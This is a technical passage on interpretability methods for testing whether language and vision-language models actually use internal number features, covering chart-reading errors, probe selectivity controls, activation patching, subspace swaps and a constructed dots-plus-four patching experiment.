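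Changing an axis also affects judgements that don't require an exact value. In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) showed ten models an ordinary chart and a misleading version of the same data, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale, for example, how much larger one bar is than another. Cutting off the bottom of the axis, which exaggerates the difference between two bars, significantly changed the ratings of seven models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Turning the axis of a line chart upside down changed the ratings of all ten.

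These changes suggest that the models judge partly by the shape of the bars or lines and don't fully correct for the axis. They don't show that the models would misread a value if asked for one, since a model may use the axis only when reporting a number.

### Logarithmic axes and answers that match a tick

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances mean equal ratios, so the distance from 100 to 1,000 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. A point a fraction *f* of the way from 100 to 1,000 has the value:

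value = 100 × 10^*f*

On a logarithmic axis, the value halfway between the ticks for 100 and 1,000 is about 316, not 550 as on a linear axis. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,119 questions about figures from biology papers, with correct answers calculated from the papers' published data. The models usually recognised a logarithmic axis but often misread values between its labelled ticks. In one case, a model answered 300 when the true value was 252.59. On such an axis, the gap between these values is about 7% of the distance from 100 to 1,000, but the answer is 19% too high. A small error in locating a point therefore produces a large error in its value.

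Errors on ordinary axes may come from another shortcut. In one bar chart with ticks labelled from 0 to 4, a bar ended visibly beyond the last tick, at 4.99. Eight of the sixteen models answered 4, and only three answered 5. The researchers suggest that models find the nearest tick and report its number or a round number close to it. A model that does this would answer correctly whenever a bar ends on a tick, so it would seem to combine height and scale.

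The best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. These figures cover all kinds of chart, and the study does not report how much of the remaining error comes from the axis.

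## How to test whether a number feature is used

A number feature is any pattern in the activations that carries a count, a written number or a scale. The tests in the preceding sections support claims of different strength about these features, because a probe can decode a count that the model doesn't use, and an edit can change the answer through a route that the model never uses without the edit. The table lists the tests in order, from those that support the weakest claims to those that support the strongest.

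| Claim and test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable: a probe | The number is easy to extract from the activations | That the model computed the number or uses it | The same probe trained on random labels; pictures in which area and layout don't reveal the number |
| Able to move the answer: steering | A direction can push the answer towards a chosen number | That ordinary inputs vary along this direction | Random directions of equal length; pushes towards wrong numbers |
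| Able to move the answer: copying a whole vector | The vector at that layer and position holds enough to change the answer | Which part of the vector matters | A donor with the same number |
| Able to move the answer: swapping a learned subspace | A few directions are enough to change the answer | That these directions do the same work in an unedited run | The whole vector at the same place; a random subspace; an untrained model |
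| Needed for the answer: deleting directions, heads or neurons | Answers get worse without them | What they encode; if nothing changes, other parts may have taken over | Deleting equally many others; an unrelated task |
| Reused in another task: swapping between tasks | One representation feeds two calculations | That the reuse extends to other numbers, tasks or models | Donors with the same number, and donors with a different question |

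A number feature can pass one test and fail the next. Dai and Fan could read the number of items from language models' activations with a linear readout, but the answers stayed the same when they held the activations fixed along the count direction. Changing a feature can also change the answer even when the feature isn't necessary, because the model may hold a second copy of the number elsewhere.

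### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe with enough training examples can learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy partly reflects the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an older language model. Their probes read a word's vector and predicted its part of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

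selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting the network to ten hidden units lowered its control score to 80.6% and barely changed its score on the real task.

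Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Several of the counting studies report curves of probe accuracy by layer, which could mislead in the same way.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticises the control task because it always gives a word the same label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises words, which makes the task an odd substitute for a language task.

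The control should match the shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Copies from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

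The same idea would suit two of the counting studies. Experimenters could shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among pictures with the same number of objects to check whether an error detector only recognises crowded pictures. They could also assign a random number to each of Alghisi and colleagues' 729 layouts to check whether a probe memorises them.

### What to copy and how to score it

Patching results depend on how the second input is made. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two methods: adding random noise to the vectors of the key words, and replacing those words with similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads for the same task. Zhang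 and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on normal text, and they recommend replacement. For counting, this suggests using a second picture with a different number of objects rather than blurring or zeroing image tokens.

Even a carefully matched pair of pictures may differ in several ways. Five dots differ from three in number, total area and the digit the model has to write, and patching measures the combined effect of all three differences. Pairs with the same total area separate number from area, and questions whose answer isn't the count separate number from the written digit.

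The direction of the copy also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from a run with the right answer into another run tests whether they are enough to restore that answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the model needs the activations it replaces. The two tests can disagree, for example when the answer requires two things at once. In the recombination example, one bar chart shows 20 (fourth tick, ticks 5 apart) and the other shows 50 (fifth tick, ticks 10 apart). Copying only the bar from the 20 chart into the 50 chart gives 40, and copying only the axis gives 25. Neither copy restores 20, so an experimenter who looked only for 20 might conclude that neither region matters. But copying either region from the 50 chart into the 20 chart is enough to change the answer from 20.

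Replacing a head can also miss that the model uses it. If two heads each carry the count and either is enough, replacing one changes nothing, even though both contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components recover about 70% of a lost effect, so replacing an important head often still has a small effect.

The choice of score can also hide or exaggerate an effect. Raising an answer's logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Both guides therefore favor the difference between two answers' logits. But this difference, like Hasani and colleagues' causal influence score, also rises when a patch only damages the original answer, so the two answers should also be checked separately.

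For multi-digit numbers, the score should cover the whole number. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, some patches of the complete activation vector looked successful when the researchers scored only the first digit. Most of these patches failed when the researchers scored the whole number, because the model had written a different number with the same first digit.

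### When part of a vector does more than the whole

A search for a causal subspace keeps the directions that best change the answer, so it can overstate their effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared learned directions with copying the whole vector at the same place, which involves no learning. On CausalGym, a benchmark of text tasks, the learned directions' median score was two to three times that of the whole vector, even though the whole vector contains them.

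Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of the whole vector = effect of the learned directions + effect of all other directions

If copying the whole vector from a five-dot run raises the margin of "5" over "3" by 4, and copying only the part along a learned direction raises it by 12, then the other directions must lower it by about 8. In an ordinary run both changes occur together, so the 12 overstates the direction's effect.

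The training goal causes most of the excess. At the last step before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, directions trained to make the donor's answer as probable as possible had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same method but trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. In earlier layers, learned directions had a larger effect than copying the whole vector at most of the places tested, including some where copying it had no significant effect.

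If swapping a "count subspace" changes the answer but copying the whole vector does not, the search for the subspace probably created the effect. *Beyond the Readout* also trained its directions to make the donor's answer more probable. Its main score is the share of swaps that produce the donor's number. On pairs where copying the whole vector would already have changed the answer, this score cannot show that the subspace has a larger effect than the whole vector.

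### Dormant routes

A swap can also work through a part of the model that ordinary inputs never activate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 · (unit 1) + 2 · (unit 2) + 1 · (unit 3)

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so unit 3 does all the work. These are the results of swapping activations from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1:

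| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal swap appears to succeed completely because it moves part of the difference in unit 1 into unit 2, where it can reach the output. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. A learned direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to encode which of two names came first in a sentence, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem than the inside of a feed-forward layer.

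Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the criticized search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also criticize Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of a direction that the next step of the network cannot read and treats a large loss of effect as a warning sign. In the tiny network, this test flags unit 3 as well, since the trimmed swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues add that the swaps in feed-forward layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure.

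The counterexample is valid, but it weakens the test more than the concern that motivated the test. In the tiny network, the diagonal direction changes the output through a unit that is zero on every real input, so the network doesn't use that direction in the sense that matters here. A simpler check, also in the table, is to swap units 1 and 2 in full, which has no effect. This is the same warning sign as a learned direction outperforming the full vector that contains it.

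### Maps that fit anything

The search in *Beyond the Readout* can only rotate the activations. A more flexible method could find numbers that the model encodes along curves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined this flexibility in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied alignment maps, which are functions that convert activations into coordinates, with one group of coordinates standing for, say, the count. An experimenter replaces that group with its values from another run, then converts the result back into activations. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any network appear to follow any algorithm.

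With a flexible enough map, the swaps gave the expected result 100% of the time on the task of naming who receives a gift in a sentence, even in untrained language models with random parameters. As training progressed, simpler maps also worked. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a good control. If a swap works equally well there, it is not evidence of what the model has learned.

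Linear maps are a reasonable limit, though researchers disagree about this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, and that some neuroscientists already find arbitrary linear maps too permissive. *Parasite Features* (2026) supports that concern, because its linear maps could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although the two are unrelated. Pure rotations are stricter, but in that study they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

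### Similar geometry with different functions

A model can use two sets of activations differently even if they have the same arrangement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 text-only models on 800 reasoning problems using CKA, a similarity score. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830). Models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so the models' shared design must account for much of the similarity.

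They also trained probes on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, and tested them on another. The probes were right 66% of the time, but deleting the directions they relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This is only weak evidence that the directions are unused. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 63% of the time, so there was little shared information to delete.

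Mathematics was an exception, since models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models tend towards the same one, but they say this explanation needs independent testing. If they are right, similar geometry might still indicate a shared method in tasks involving numbers.

*Beyond the Readout* fitted a rotation that turns the activations for any typed sum into those for the next number, for example 41 into 42. Without refitting, the same rotation found the next number in 65% to 70% of cases in the other conditions, including pictured sums. The match is between average activations, so it doesn't show that the model itself ever adds one in this way.

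### A constructed example: dots plus four

The following test is invented, to show what would count as evidence that a model reuses a visual count. The receiver run sees three dots, and the question asks for the number of dots plus four, so the model answers 7. The donor run sees five dots, and the question asks only how many there are. The experimenter swaps the count subspace from the donor into the receiver at a middle layer, at the last position before the answer. The three main outcomes have different meanings:

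- **9:** the model added 4 to the donor's count, so the count feeds the sum.
- **5:** the subspace held the answer that the donor run was about to write.
- **7:** the model did not use the subspace at that layer and position.

All these numbers have a single digit, so scoring the first digit is the same as scoring the whole answer.

The experimenter should learn the subspace from counting questions alone and then keep it fixed. If the search also trained on the dots-plus-four question with 9 as its target, it might create the pathway it was supposed to detect. The test pictures should also have new layouts.

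The answer 5 is ambiguous, because the swap might have carried over the instruction "only count" together with the count. Other donors help to separate the explanations. The table shows the expected answers when the receiver's own answer is 7:

| Donor | If the count feeds the sum | If the subspace holds the donor's answer | If the model doesn't use it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dots, asked to count | 9 | 5 | 7 |
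| Three dots in another layout, asked to count | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Five dots, asked for dots plus one | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Five red dots, asked for the colour | 9, if the count is present | "red", or a damaged answer | 7 |
| Five dots, asked to count, with a random subspace | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The donor with three dots tests whether the swap changes only the number. If the answer changed from 7, the subspace would also carry the layout, the instruction or the answer. If swapping from the donor that asks for dots plus one gave an answer of 4, the swap would have moved the number to add but not the count, since 3 + 1 = 4.

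The random subspace used as a control must have the same number of dimensions as the learned one. Fully random directions are a weak control, so *Beyond the Readout* drew its random subspaces from the directions along which the activations vary most.

A donor run in which the model is asked about colour tests whether it brings the count to the last position even when it isn't asked for the count. This donor doesn't help with swaps at the image tokens, because the question doesn't affect those tokens if the picture comes first. Swapping all of them in an early layer would make the model answer 9 anyway.

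Repeating the swap at every layer should give answers that change with depth. If the model adds at the last position, swaps at early layers should give 7 because the count hasn't reached that position yet. Swaps at later layers should give 9, and swaps after the addition should give 5 or 7. Feucht and colleagues saw a comparable change in text, where the starting month stopped controlling Llama-3.1-8B's answer after layer 18. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Che and colleagues' results suggest starting the swaps at about layer 15, where the count begins to move to the last position.

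Copying the whole vector is a useful comparison, but it cannot replace the subspace swap, because it carries the donor's question as well as its count. An answer of 5 would therefore be unsurprising. In experiments on text, Shan and colleagues copied the whole vector at the final layer, which moved the donor's count into the answer in 31 of 40 pairs for a Qwen model and in all 40 for a Gemma model. They note that such a copy cannot separate the count from the code for the numeral. To check the patching code, they also copied each run's activations into itself, which left every answer unchanged.

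### Published tests of reuse

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have taken a count or chart value that a model read from an image and patched it into a further calculation. The closest full example is in text, where Feucht and colleagues copied activations from typed sums into questions about months. The model tended to answer "February" rather than "14", which is equivalent to answering 9 rather than 5 in the dots example. They also tested month questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching activations from these two cases into a typed sum made the model write different numbers, so the copied activations held the sum rather than the month.

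Work on images covers parts of the test. Niu and colleagues combined a bar's height with an axis scale from another chart, but both are inputs to a single reading, and the resulting value isn't used in a second calculation. Hasani and colleagues came closer, because their model continued counting shapes from a total copied from another picture, though only about half the time and only within the counting task. Pang and colleagues trained their small model to judge whether the counts on a board and in a string of letters were equal, but they tested this second use of the count only through the model's answers.

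A chart version would need only a small change to Niu and colleagues' materials. The receiver question could be how far a bar is above 10, and the donor question could be the value of a taller bar. If the donor's bar is at 25 and the receiver's is at 20, the answer should be 10 from the receiver alone, 15 if the model reuses the donor's value, and 25 if it copies the donor's answer.
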